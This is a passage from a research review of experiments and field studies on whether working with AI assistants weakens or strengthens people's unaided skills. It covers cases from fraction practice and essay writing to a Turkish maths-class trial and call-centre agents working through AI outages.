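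That is about half a question out of ten, and the range of uncertainty runs from almost nothing to about twice the estimate. This figure averages over everyone who was allowed to use AI, including the third who didn't use it. For those who used AI because they were allowed to, Contractor and Reyes estimate a gain of about 0.4 standard deviations on both tests.

Graders rated the essays students wrote with access to the AI slightly higher overall, but the difference could have been chance. A week later, when everyone wrote a second essay alone, the students who had previously had access did better on writing style (by 0.30 standard deviations) and relevance to the question (by 0.26). They did not do reliably better on accuracy, evidence, organisation or overall quality. With that many measures, one or two could show a benefit by chance, so the essays are weaker evidence than the tests.

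Although staff watched the room, 4.9% of the control group cheated, and the rate was 12.6 percentage points higher among students who were allowed AI. Contractor and Reyes calculate that this could account for up to a third of the gain on the first test. But cheating on a five-question test would not help anyone remember the material a week later.

Both groups rated their knowledge about the same, although one scored higher. The gains were close to zero among students in the lowest quarter by grades or admission test scores, so the average gain may not apply to weaker students.

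Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, also found no loss. They asked 1,174 adults in Argentina to read an email from a boss, work out from several documents what had gone wrong in a business, and write a reply. Those with an AI assistant wrote much better replies. After the assistant was taken away, they did no worse than the control group at explaining the cause of the problem and recalling details. Less-educated participants did slightly better (by 0.17 standard deviations).

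But these questions came immediately and concerned the same business problem. Someone who had read the AI's diagnosis could repeat it without being able to diagnose another business, and the small gain came entirely from the question about the cause. Cruces and colleagues accordingly don't present it as a general test of skill. Among people who had asked the AI for a lot of help, those who had spent longer on the task did much better afterwards than those who had rushed, although their replies with the AI had been equally good. (People chose how long to spend, so this comparison has the same weakness as the one between hints and answers.)

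### Why the results differ

The table compares the experiments. The last column shows, in standard deviations, how much unaided scores differed between people who had access to AI earlier and people who did not.

| Work with the AI | Test without it | Delay | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving fractions (second experiment) | Three more fractions | None | −0.20 |
| Answering reading questions | Three more reading questions | None | −0.42 |
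| Programming with Trio | Quiz on debugging, reading code and concepts | Minutes | −0.74 |
| Diagnosing a business problem | Questions about the same problem | None | +0.17 for less-educated people, no reliable difference for others |
| Reading about a topic and writing an essay | Multiple-choice questions on the topic | Minutes | +0.27 |
| The same | New questions on the topic | One week | +0.27 |

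Chance alone is unlikely to explain the disagreement. Even the smallest loss, in the second fraction experiment, differs from the students' gain by about three times the margin that chance would typically produce.

The best explanation may be that the AI replaced different kinds of work. With fractions, it could do exactly what the test would later require, so people lost some practice each time it supplied an answer. With Trio, it spared people many of the errors that would have taught them to debug. Middlebury's students could have it draft their essays, but their first test covered facts and concepts. Students with access to AI spent about the same total time as the others, but less of it writing and more of it reading and searching. Handing over some of the drafting may have left them more time for the part of the work that the test measured.

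Results for the students who delegated the most support this explanation. Contractor and Reyes had a language model read the chat logs and separate students who had the AI do the work from those who used it to help them do it themselves. The students who had the AI do the work wrote much better essays while they had it, but lost the entire advantage a week later. On the multiple-choice tests, however, even these students scored above the control group, by 0.33 standard deviations at first and 0.19 a week later. The second figure is not reliably different from zero, and the group included only about two dozen students, who had chosen to work this way. Still, they did not show the kind of loss that Trio's delegators did. So the way people use an AI probably can't explain the disagreement by itself, and it also matters whether the test covers the work they handed over.

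An AI may also be better at teaching facts than procedures. A clear explanation of how carbon capture works can be enough for someone to answer a question about it, but few people can learn to debug a program from an explanation alone. None of the experiments compared facts and procedures within one subject, so this is a guess.

The studies also differed in their incentives. At Middlebury, each correct answer earned a ticket in a lottery with $100 prizes, and students who finished early still had to stay in the room. They had a reason to learn and little else to do with the time they saved. The programmers were paid a flat fee and told to hurry, and the people doing fractions had no financial incentive to answer correctly. Contractor and Reyes warn that students outside the laboratory often use AI to finish sooner, so they might learn more per minute but less overall.

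The delay before testing is harder to interpret. The experiment with the longest delay found a benefit, though one might expect a benefit from AI to fade and a loss to grow. The immediate tests may exaggerate the harm, because people who have just lost an assistant may be annoyed or need a few minutes to adjust. This seems more likely for the fractions, where the assistant was removed in the middle of a series, than for the Trio quiz, which was a separate stage. Results from other delayed tests are also mixed. Contractor and Reyes cite two experiments that found gains after a day or a week, while Liu and colleagues cite one by Barcaui in which undergraduates who had used AI for coursework showed lasting losses.

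Contractor and Reyes also combined 22 results from 13 other randomised experiments and found an average gain of 0.18 standard deviations on unaided tests. The losses often came from settings where the AI could do the practice for the learner, as in the classroom trial by Bastani and colleagues, where unrestricted access lowered exam scores. The gains often came from designs that used the AI as a coach, such as classroom practice guided by a teacher or a tutor based on the course text. The average would be lower if it included the fraction experiments and the Trio experiment. The tools also differ so much that the average is a poor guide to the effect of any one of them. Some experiments find no lasting change. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes one by Karny and colleagues in which people did better with AI but afterwards showed neither a loss of skill nor a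 lasting benefit.

### Brain recordings

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known experiment of this kind, and one of the weakest. The researchers recorded the electrical brain activity of 54 people while they wrote essays using ChatGPT, a search engine or no tools. Each person used the same method for three sessions. In a fourth, people who had used ChatGPT wrote without tools, and vice versa.

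The ChatGPT users showed the weakest connectivity, a measure of how closely activity in different parts of the brain is linked. They also felt the least ownership of their essays and were the worst at quoting from them. Those who wrote without ChatGPT in the fourth session still showed lower engagement. Kosmyna and colleagues called the downside of such habits "cognitive debt". *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) notes that others have since borrowed the term for different problems, such as a team's fading understanding of its own software.

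Only 18 people took part in the fourth session, the only one in which ChatGPT users lost the AI. Some switched from ChatGPT to writing alone, and the rest did the reverse. Nobody wrote a fourth essay alone after writing three alone, so the former ChatGPT users had no proper control group.

*Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Stanković, Hirche and colleagues, 2026) lists further problems with the study. Stanković and colleagues estimate that it needed about 159 participants. The fourth session reused earlier essay topics, so familiarity could have affected the results. The original researchers ran up to 1,000 statistical tests on the brain recordings and did not make clear how they corrected for this. The original paper also contradicts itself, reporting in one place that former ChatGPT users quoted their essays more accurately than the people who had switched to ChatGPT, and in another the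 reverse.

Stanković and colleagues point out that lower connectivity could reflect a shift of attention, a different strategy or less motivation, so it doesn't show a loss of skill either. Someone whose AI is writing the essay has less to do, so their brain activity is likely to differ from that of someone writing alone. Poor recall of a text that ChatGPT largely wrote is also unsurprising.

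## Experiments on dividing a task between person and AI

People who asked an AI for hints tended to do better without it afterwards than people who asked for answers, but both groups had chosen what to ask for. To learn which parts of a task people can hand over without losing skill, researchers have to divide the task themselves and randomly assign people to the different divisions.

### Explanations without answers

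One way to divide a decision is to let the AI supply the relevant facts and leave the conclusion to the person. Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, tested this with a nutrition quiz. Participants saw two meals and picked the one with more fat, protein, fibre or carbohydrate. Each question depended on one fact, such as avocados being high in fat. Each fact came up in three questions, one before any AI help, one with it and one afterwards without it.

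Three experiments each tested a different form of help from a simulated AI. In one, the AI recommended a meal and stated the relevant fact. In another, it did both only after participants had given their own answer. In the third, it stated the fact without recommending a meal. Participants also answered questions about some facts without the AI. For some of these, they learned only whether their answer was right, and for others they also read the fact.

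The table shows how much people improved on the first question, as a share of the possible improvement. Someone who goes from 50% to 75% right scores 0.5.

| What the AI did | With the AI's help | Later, after the AI's help | Later, after right-or-wrong feedback | Later, after feedback and the fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended a meal and stated the fact | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| Did the same after people had answered | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.35 |
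| Stated only the fact | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.32 |

All three kinds of help improved people's decisions at the time, but only the fact on its own taught them more than right-or-wrong feedback (r = 0.23, where 0.1 is a small effect and 0.3 a medium one). A repeat of that experiment found the same result. Leaving out the recommendation did not visibly reduce immediate accuracy, but the three designs are hard to rank because each experiment used different people.

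In the earlier meal experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, designs that included answering first reduced over-reliance. In Gajos and Mamykina's experiment, answering first did not improve learning. They suggest that people may have accepted or rejected the AI's answer without working through the explanation. If so, an active role can help people reject wrong AI answers without helping them learn to do the task themselves.

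The facts left people little to work out. Once they knew that avocados are fatty, they only had to find the avocado, so even a small remaining step may be enough for learning. But the AI was always right, so nobody had to reason from a false "fact". The screen also drew attention to the explanation when there was no recommendation, and to the recommended answer when there was one. The quiz took about six minutes, so it didn't measure what people remembered the next day.

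### Choosing the help, and changing the explanation

If some kinds of help are better for accuracy and others for learning, a program could choose between them as a person works. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained such a program on records of 142 people who had picked exercises for fictional characters. It could choose among four kinds of help, including an explanation alone and advice on request. One version aimed at accurate decisions with the AI, and another at correct answers on a later test without it.

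In experiments with 316 and 964 people, the version of the program designed to improve accuracy did so reliably. The version designed to improve learning raised scores on the later test only in the smaller experiment, and only among people low in need for cognition. People using it also made less accurate decisions while they had the AI. The researchers think the program had too weak a signal to learn from and had no form of help to offer that reliably teaches people. People low in need for cognition seldom asked for advice when it was given only on request, so a system that waits for requests may not reach them.

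The same team then looked for a better kind of help by keeping the AI's recommendation but changing the explanation (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024, *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*). The 628 participants chose the best of seven exercises for characters such as Natalie, a retired 62-year-old woman who wants to build muscle and become more flexible. The AI recommended pilates for her. An ordinary explanation listed everything in favour of pilates, while a contrastive explanation mentioned that many people would choose resistance training and explained only why pilates was better, which was that it does more for flexibility. The researchers had predicted the popular choice from the answers of people who worked without AI.

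After 14 problems with help, participants solved five alone. Those who had read contrastive explanations got 47% right, compared with 39% after ordinary explanations and 32% with no AI at any point. The gap between the two kinds of explanation was 0.35 standard deviations, or less than half a question. It had almost no price, since accuracy with the AI was 56% with contrastive explanations and 58% with ordinary ones, not a reliable difference. (The comparison with the group that had no AI is less secure, because the researchers excluded people who scored below 20% only if they had used AI.)

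So people can still learn when an AI gives them a recommendation, if the explanation addresses the mistake they are likely to make. But people who learned more were no better at overseeing the AI. The AI was wrong on about 29% of the problems, and on those problems both groups followed it 58% of the time. This may be partly because the alternative in the contrastive explanation was also wrong.

Another group answered first and then read why the AI's answer differed from theirs. They got 43% right on the final test, which was not reliably different from the scores of people given either kind of explanation in advance. However, they felt less competent than people who had read the explanation before answering.

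These designs may also help some people more than others. In Gajos and Mamykina's experiments, people high in need for cognition learned more from the fact alone (0.39) than low scorers did (0.26). That gap didn't appear with contrastive explanations, but they worked better for people more willing to consider evidence against their own beliefs.

### Letting the AI decide during training

Factories face a similar choice when they train workers on systems that may later fail. For *Practice With Less AI Makes Perfect*, Passalacqua, Pellerin and colleagues (2024) had students inspect snowshoes at a training factory in France. Each student received 30 nearly finished snowshoes, six of them with an assembly error, and had to find the errors and finish assembling the rest. Some students worked without AI. Others saw an AI's suggestion but decided themselves. The rest had to accept the AI's decision,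 which gave them even less control than passive oversight.

Some of the students then inspected another 30 snowshoes without AI. Those whose AI had made the decisions during training were worse at spotting errors than those whose AI had only made suggestions (p = 0.022), and probably worse than those who had trained without AI (p = 0.052). The students who had received suggestions did about as well as those who had trained without AI. The groups did not differ reliably in speed.

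The type of training had a large effect on spotting errors, accounting for about 30% of the variation that personality did not explain. But judging from the statistics, only about 33 people took this test, roughly 11 in each group, because the experiment was part of a larger one. With so few people, the estimate could be far too high.

The groups' AIs also differed in reliability. The AI that made suggestions missed one of the six errors, and students knew how reliable it was, whereas the AI that decided was always right. Students who received suggestions may have stayed alert because they knew the AI could fail, rather than because they had the final say. The test was also easy in some ways, since the researchers had shown everyone the six possible errors at the start and students only had to recognise them.

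There is less evidence that partial automation improved motivation and engagement. Only three of 13 measures taken during training differed reliably between the groups. Students who received suggestions felt more in control than those whose AI decided, saw more point in the training and moved more steadily, which the researchers treat as a sign of engagement. They didn't report feeling more absorbed or energetic. All three groups, including the one that later did worst, felt about equally competent during training, with averages above 4.25 out of 5. The researchers compared speed and accuracy statistically only after training, so it is unclear how much, if at all, partial automation reduced either one during training.

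Leaving people the harder part of a task can also backfire. *Comparing Zealous and Restrained AI Recommendations in a Real-World Human-AI Collaboration Task* (2024) describes an experiment in which people marked faces in videos. One AI suggested too many faces, so people had to remove the wrong ones. Another suggested too few, so people had to find the missing ones. After two to three weeks, everyone worked without AI.

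Novices who had been finding missing faces became much slower, even though they had practised more of what they now had to do. Experienced annotators did not, and neither did people who had worked with the AI that suggested too many faces. The researchers suggest that the novices had got used to the AI's incomplete work and come to see it as good enough. That would explain missed faces better than it explains slow work, so the cause remains uncertain. Still, beginners may learn from an AI's output what finished work looks like, however much of the task they practise themselves.

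### Showing learners what they hand over

Some AI tutors, like the one Bastani and colleagues tested in schools, refuse to give complete answers. Maier and colleagues point out that this can discourage weaker learners, and that other learners get around the restriction. Maier's team therefore let learners decide how to divide the task with the AI, and randomly assigned feedback on that division.

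In August 2026, 704 adults in the UK practised ten fraction problems and then solved six new ones alone. During practice, most had an assistant that explained how to approach a problem and gave the complete answer only if asked. The researchers counted a problem as "answer offloading" if the person asked for the value of the whole expression at any point.

After each practice problem, some participants saw feedback that a language model had written based on their chat with the assistant. It described how they had used the assistant, explained what this meant for their practice, and suggested something to notice about their understanding on the next problems. A chart showed who had done the working, on a scale from "All with you" to "Mostly the assistant". The feedback never told participants how much help to ask for.

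Another group earned points for correct answers: ten if they had asked for no more than guidance, five for an intermediate result, and one for the complete answer. A further group received both the feedback and the points.

| | Asked for the complete answer | Right during practice | Right alone afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 68% | 65% |
| AI only | 18% | 77% | 62% |
| AI with feedback | 13% | 79% | 67% |
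| AI with points for doing more alone | 15% | 74% | 58% |
| AI with both | 10% | 78% | 64% |

Across the groups with and without the points system, feedback reduced answer offloading from about 16.5% of problems to 11.5%. It raised the share of test problems that people solved alone from about 60% to 65.5%, a gain of a third of a problem on a six-problem test, or roughly 0.17 standard deviations. Accuracy during practice did not fall, though people had to read the feedback after every problem.

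Maier and colleagues' own model, which allows for differences between people, gives larger effects. In that model, feedback multiplied the odds of asking for a complete answer by 0.47 and the odds of solving a test problem by 1.51. But the range of uncertainty for the test result runs from 0.98 to 2.33, which includes 1.00, or no effect, and the range for asking for a complete answer also reaches 1.00. Both results pass the usual threshold only because the researchers had decided in advance to test for a change in one direction.

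Feedback seems to have mainly reduced consecutive requests for complete answers. About 38% of people with feedback alone asked for at least one complete answer, almost the same share as among people with only the AI. But after asking for one, people asked for the next one too 70% of the time without feedback and 56% of the time with it.

Fewer requests may not fully explain the better test scores. Among people with AI, those who handed over 10 percentage points more of the practice problems had 0.68 times the odds of solving a test problem. Even if handing over answers caused the whole difference, a reduction of 5 points would multiply the odds by only about 1.2 (1/√0.68), compared with the model's estimate of 1.51 for feedback. Feedback may also have made people think harder about the problems they did themselves, or chance may have exaggerated its effect.

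People with feedback did about as well on the test as people who had never had the AI, so at best the feedback prevented a loss. It isn't clear that there was a loss to prevent, because people who had the AI without feedback scored 3 percentage points below those who never had it, a difference that could easily be chance. The uncertainty is about 8 points in each direction, so the result is also compatible with the 6-point loss that Liu and colleagues found with fractions. Maier and colleagues suggest that their assistant did less harm because people had to deliberately ask for a complete answer, and fewer than 40% of those who had the AI without feedback ever did.

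The points system made people use the assistant less, but it did not reliably reduce requests for complete answers or improve test scores. People may also have avoided useful guidance, even though it was free. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, the logic-puzzle experiment, also provides only weak evidence for making help expensive. People's rate of earning rewards rose by 1.32 when help was cheap, 1.66 when it was expensive and 1.95 when they had no AI. This is the order one would expect if help replaces practice, but even the largest difference, between cheap help and no AI, could be due to chance (one-sided p just under 0.10).

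Other recent experiments have divided more open-ended work between people and AI. Maier and colleagues describe one on note-taking, in which partial assistance kept people more mentally engaged than full automation. In another, an AI asked people questions to draw out their own ideas instead of supplying ideas. The quality of the ideas did not decline and people still felt that the ideas were theirs, but the work took more effort. However, people can be engaged in a task and feel ownership of the result without getting better at the task.

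### A worked example: five steps of a data analysis

Most of these experiments used tasks with a single decision or a short calculation, while office work usually has several steps that call for different skills. Suppose a new analyst has to find out whether a shop's loyalty card makes customers spend more. She has to:

1. decide which customers and periods to compare
2. clean the sales records
3. choose a statistical method
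4. write and run the code
5. check the result and explain what it means.

Suppose this takes her six hours by hand, four of them on cleaning and coding. The table shows three ways to divide the work. The last two columns are inferences from the experiments, none of which tested these divisions.

| Division | Practice left to her | Likely result without the AI | Likely price |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI does all five steps and she reads the report | Reading a finished analysis | Little improvement at any step, though she may remember facts about this shop | Almost no time, but she may miss errors |
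| The AI cleans the data and writes the code, and she does the rest | Planning the comparison, choosing the method, interpreting the result | Improvement at planning and interpreting, little at cleaning or coding | Two hours, plus time to check the AI's work |
| She does all five steps, and the AI supplies relevant facts but no solutions | All five steps | The most improvement overall | About six hours, and perhaps more mistakes in this analysis |

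In the last arrangement, the AI might mention that people who join loyalty schemes often spent more than others before they joined. She would still have to work out that comparing members with non-members is misleading, and that she should look at how each customer's spending changed. This resembles the quiz in which people were told that avocados are fatty and had to find the right meal themselves, although she has much more left to work out. If she can't do it, the fact alone won't help her, and a contrastive explanation of why the obvious comparison is misleading might teach her more.

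The prediction for the first arrangement has the most support, because people learned little from recommendations with ordinary explanations and did worse after training with an AI that decided for them. The middle arrangement is the most attractive, because it saves most of the analyst's time and leaves her the steps that need the most judgement. The prediction for it assumes that she can learn those steps separately from the others. For example, if the AI deletes refunds when it cleans the records, customers who return a lot of goods will appear to spend more than they do. An analyst who has never cleaned sales data may not think to check for this, even if she has had a lot of practice at interpreting results.

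Researchers could test whether delegating a step to AI weakens only the skill used in that step. They could have an AI do one of the five steps, chosen at random for each analyst, over several projects, and later test everyone on all five steps without it. If analysts fell behind only on the step they had delegated, a company could choose which skills its analysts keep. If those who had delegated data cleaning also did worse at interpreting results, delegating it would have saved time but weakened both skills.

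## Field studies in schools and workplaces

Field studies involve students and employees who may use AI for months on work they will have to repeat. Laboratory experiments on AI and skill rarely last more than an hour, and most participants never need the skill again. However, in field studies researchers usually have less control over who uses the AI and how.

A school can assign classes to different tools at random. In a natural experiment, an outside event, such as a technical failure, changes who has access to AI. Without either, researchers can measure how results changed after AI arrived, preferably comparing this with the change among people or tasks that AI affected less. That comparison works only if both groups would have changed in the same way without AI.

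### A chatbot and a tutor in mathematics classes

In *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, Bastani and colleagues tested two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 on nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. PNAS published the study in 2025 as *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. About fifty classes took part in four 90-minute sessions. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, and students practised it and then took an exam without books or laptops. Every exam problem resembled one of the practice problems. The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to practise with an open chatbot, a guided tutor, or only their textbook and notes.

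The open chatbot had hidden instructions to tutor students but also to follow their requests carefully, so a student who asked for the answer usually got one. The guided tutor had instructions not to give the full solution. It had to ask what the student had tried, give the smallest hint possible, and say more only if the student was still stuck.

Teachers supplied the tutor with a correct solution to each problem and a list of likely mistakes. One problem asked for the line through the point (−2, 3) that is parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. The right slope is 2/3, but the teachers expected some students to answer 2. The tutor was to warn those students that the equation wasn't yet in the form that shows the slope directly. It was to ask students who had not started what they knew about the slopes of parallel lines.

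The table shows average scores out of 100, adjusted for differences such as earlier grades.

| | Practice | Exam without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28 | 32 |
| Open chatbot | 42 | 27 |
| Guided tutor | 65 | 32 |

The open chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and the guided tutor by 127%. On the exam, students who had used the open chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI, a difference of 5.4 points out of 100 (uncertainty range about 1 to 10 points). This is about 0.2 standard deviations, roughly the loss that Liu and colleagues found in their second fraction experiment. The guided tutor made no reliable difference to exam scores, although the students who used it thought they had done better.

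The exam took place in the same session as the practice, so although the trial ran over a semester, it doesn't show whether the loss lasted even a day. As in other immediate tests, part of the drop may be a reaction to losing access to the AI.

GPT-4 was also weak by current standards. When Bastani and colleagues asked the open chatbot for the answer to each of the 57 practice problems ten times, it was right only 51% of the time. These errors seem to account for most of the gap between the open chatbot and the tutor during practice. For a problem that GPT-4 always got right, the researchers' statistical model implies a gain of about 36 points with the open chatbot and 34 with the tutor.

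The chatbot's errors probably don't explain most of the loss on the exam. If its faulty reasoning had misled students, they should have done especially badly on exam problems that matched the ones it got wrong, but they didn't reliably do so. Its arithmetic errors also lowered practice scores about as much as its reasoning errors, although students should have found them easier to spot. Bastani and colleagues conclude that many students were copying its answers. Their estimates leave some doubt, because the exam loss for a problem the chatbot always got right was 3.5 points and could have been due to chance. A current model would make few such errors, so an open chatbot built on one would probably raise practice scores further, but its effect on the exam is harder to predict.

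The guided tutor withheld answers and also had the teachers' solutions, so the trial can't show for certain which feature protected exam scores. Withholding answers seems more important, since the chatbot's errors had little visible effect on the exam. Withholding answers also changed how students used the AI. Students with the open chatbot mostly asked for answers, while those with the tutor increasingly asked for help or offered their own attempts.

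Learners may ask for too much help even when they want to improve. Poulidis, Bastani and Bastani ran a field experiment with 216 chess club members who trained online for 12 weeks (Glessmer, 2026, *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*). All the players received automatic tips at critical moments, and some could also ask the program to reveal a move (the project's *Research platform overview*). The players who could ask improved by 30%, and the others improved by 64% (Knowledge at Wharton, *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning?*). Those who could ask knew they relied on the AI too much, but they used it more and more (INSEAD Knowledge, *How On-Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*).

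### Ten years of mathematics problems

Most students use AI without a researcher assigning it to them, and many don't report it. In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, published in May 2026, Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues therefore looked for signs of AI use in 3.2 million records from ALEKS, a website for learning mathematics. The records show students from the fifth grade to college working on problems between 2015 and 2025.

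Some of these were word problems, which a student could copy into a chatbot in seconds. Others required students to read a graph and move parts of it on the screen, so there was no text that would let a chatbot do the work. If students used AI to save effort, the time they spent on word problems should have fallen relative to graph problems after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Rismanchian and colleagues estimated the change with this model:

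log(time) = topic's usual level + quarter's usual level + β × W × T

W is 1 for word problems and 0 for graph problems, and T counts the quarters since ChatGPT's release. For college students, β was −0.0284, a fall of 2.8% per quarter for word problems relative to graph problems. Over eleven quarters, this comes to 27% (e^(−0.0284 × 11) is about 0.73). The fall was 31% in high school and 9% in middle school, with no detectable change in fifth grade. This pattern fits AI use as the explanation, since older students usually have more freedom to use AI.

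The 27% estimate is for the end of the period and assumes that the gap grew steadily. When the researchers instead assumed a single drop after ChatGPT's release, they got 10% for college and 14% for high school. Before ChatGPT, older students had been getting slightly slower at word problems relative to graph problems, so the steady-growth estimates may be too low.

Students may spend less time studying because they are learning faster. Möller, Fabietti and colleagues (2024), in *Revolutionising Distance Learning*, estimated that an AI teaching assistant cut university students' study time by about 27%, and they interpreted the reduction this way.

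To check whether students were learning less, Rismanchian and colleagues looked at a test that more than 400 American colleges use to place students in their first mathematics course. Some students take it under supervision and others alone. The researchers used questions that the test program had inserted at random, because it normally chooses questions based on how well a student is doing.

| Change on word problems relative to graph problems, over eleven quarters | Supervised | Unsupervised |
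|---|---|---|
| Time spent answering | No change | −12% |
| Odds of a correct answer | −25% | +85% |

The odds of a correct answer are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so a 25% fall in the odds doesn't mean 25% fewer correct answers. If students had previously got 60% of the word problems right, they would now get about 53% right with supervision and about 74% without it. The supervised result is based on only 6,698 answers, and the fall from 60% could be between almost nothing and 14 percentage points.

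### What else could explain the pattern?

Many students very likely used AI when unsupervised. A faster website or better students should also have shortened the time spent on graph problems, but that time stayed stable. ALEKS added no AI help that could have changed how students worked. Students had not simply become quicker at word problems either, because they took as long as before under supervision.

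The evidence that this use reduced their knowledge is weaker. Rismanchian and colleagues argue that only AI could make scores fall on supervised tests and rise on unsupervised ones. But students might have used AI during unsupervised tests while something else made them worse at word problems. For example, students who reached college in 2024 had spent part of their schooling in the pandemic. If their reading had suffered, word problems would have become harder for them than graph problems. The results barely changed when the researchers left out tests taken during the early pandemic, but the remaining data still included later students whose schooling the pandemic had disrupted.

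The study times and the test scores also come from different groups. Nobody can therefore check whether the students who hurried through their practice were the ones who later got the answers wrong. (Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS, and the fifth had been an intern there.)

If students did learn less, one reason may simply be that they stopped sooner, which Contractor and Reyes warned could happen outside the laboratory.

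A study of 26,000 students found a similar combination of faster homework and worse exams, according to The Decoder's *A 26000 student study shows AI's hidden learning cost*. Six months after students first used AI, their homework scores had risen by 18% and their average time per assignment had fallen from 64 minutes to 45, but their scores on monthly closed-book exams had fallen by 20%. Their entrance exam scores fell by 18% to 24%, though the full drop took about two years to appear, much longer than any experiment has lasted.

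The researchers compared students who had started using AI with students who had not yet, and relied on students' own reports of when they had started. If students turned to AI because they were falling behind, their exam scores might have dropped anyway, but that would less easily explain why their homework improved.

Comparing results before and after a change of exam format gives even weaker evidence about learning. *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence* (2026) describes a university course, taken by 1,066 students over five years, that switched from a take-home exam that allowed AI to a supervised exam. The failure rate had been between 2% and 6%, and it rose to 18.4% after the switch. However, the rate was already low in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so the take-home format may have let weak students pass even without AI.

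### What happened when a call centre's AI failed

In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) studied 5,172 customer-service agents, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions by chat for a large software company. Starting in late 2020, the company gave some agents an AI assistant trained on past conversations, with extra weight on those of the best agents. The assistant suggested replies and linked to technical documents. Only the agents saw the suggestions, which they could use, edit or ignore. On average, they followed 38% of them.

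Agents got access at different times, mainly because only two people could train them to use the assistant. The researchers compared agents who had access with those who didn't, allowing for their experience and earlier performance. Managers decided who got access first, so assignment was not random, but a pilot that chose agents at random produced similar gains.

Agents solved 15% more problems per hour with the AI assistant. The least skilled fifth improved by 36%, while the most skilled fifth did not improve. New agents with the assistant performed as well after two months as those without it did after more than six. They might have learned faster or just copied good suggestions.

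The assistant sometimes failed for a few minutes or a few hours. One September morning, for example, an engineer crashed it while testing how much traffic it could handle. These outages were a natural experiment, because the agents had not chosen to work without help. If agents had come to depend on the assistant, their chats during outages should have been longer than before they had it.

When the AI assistant was down, agents' chats were shorter than they had been before the agents started using it. After only a month with the assistant, agents were hardly faster during outages than they had been before, but after three months they were clearly faster. When the assistant was working, chats became shorter almost immediately and then stayed about the same length. The slower improvement during outages is what one would expect if agents were gradually learning something they could use alone.

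The evidence is only suggestive. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that chats were 15% to 25% shorter during outages, compared with 10% to 15% when the assistant was working. Losing the assistant is unlikely to have made agents faster, so the outages may have coincided with easier problems, or the estimates may be noisy. The researchers also knew only how long each of these chats took, not whether it solved the customer's problem.

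Agents who had followed the assistant's suggestions closely in their first month became faster during outages, while those who had often ignored them did not. But agents chose how closely to follow the suggestions, and those keenest to learn may have followed more of them. A company could get better evidence by switching the assistant off for randomly chosen agents. Random assignment is possible in this kind of work. In *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly gave some of Alibaba's customer-service agents an AI assistant, although they were studying service performance with it.

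The outages provide better evidence about beginners gaining skill than about experts losing it. The best agents had the most skill to lose, and they followed more of the assistant's suggestions over time, even though it slightly lowered the quality of their work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that these agents may have relied on it too much. An average improvement during outages could hide a loss among them, which is one reason to look separately at experienced professionals, such as doctors who perform colonoscopies.

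### Why the school and the call centre differ

| | Open chatbot at school | Assistant in the call centre |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI gave | Complete answers, about half of them right | Suggested replies and links to documents |
| What the person still had to do | Write down the answer | Choose a reply and carry on the conversation |
| Feedback | Little before the exam | The customer's reaction |
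| Rewards | Grades for both practice and exam | Bonuses for speed and solved problems |
| Training without the AI | Exercises on the day's topic | Short weekly coaching sessions |
| Measure of unaided performance | Exam in the same session | Length of chats during outages, over several months |

There is good evidence that the kind of help a tool gives matters. In the trial by Bastani and colleagues, students with an open chatbot or a guided tutor did the same exercises and took the same exams, but only the open chatbot lowered exam scores. The kind of help can't be the whole explanation, because the guided tutor only prevented a loss, whereas the agents seem to have improved.

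Agents also had more left to do themselves. A chat lasted about 40 minutes, much of it spent diagnosing the problem, so an agent could not finish the job by copying one reply. Even when the assistant was working, it offered no suggestions in 30% to 40% of chats. This gave agents regular practice without it, which may have helped them remember what they had learned.

The agents who followed the AI most closely seem to have learned the most, so scepticism of it does not seem to explain their learning. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that agents had to try a suggested reply, such as a question that narrows down the fault, to find out whether it worked. Close reliance may therefore help people learn if they can see the results and soon have to do similar work themselves. A student who copied an answer might not have known whether it was right, or why.

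Incentives probably explain less than one might expect. The students had a reason to learn from the practice because their exams counted towards their grades. But those with the open chatbot didn't realise they were learning less, so they had no obvious reason to change what they were doing. The agents' bonuses, which managers put at 20% to 40% of their pay, rewarded results rather than learning, but an agent who understood a problem could solve it faster the next time.

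Tsipursky (2026), in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It*, also suggests that agents learned by revising replies and seeing how customers reacted, but he treats this as a hypothesis because neither study tested it against other explanations. The two studies also measured different outcomes. An agent may finish a chat sooner because she has learned to write clearer English, whereas a student has to solve the exam problem.

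The agents may also have gained more because they had little other training. Their managers could review only a few conversations a week, and often told them to work faster without explaining how. The AI gave them examples of good work throughout the day. At school, the open chatbot replaced exercises that teachers had designed to prepare students for the exam. An employer who already gives new staff plenty of supervised practice might therefore see a smaller benefit than the call centre did, or a loss if the AI replaces that practice.

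## The unaided skill of doctors and pilots after regular automation

Colonoscopy offers a better test of whether experts lose skill than the call centre did, because clinics routinely record what experienced doctors find.

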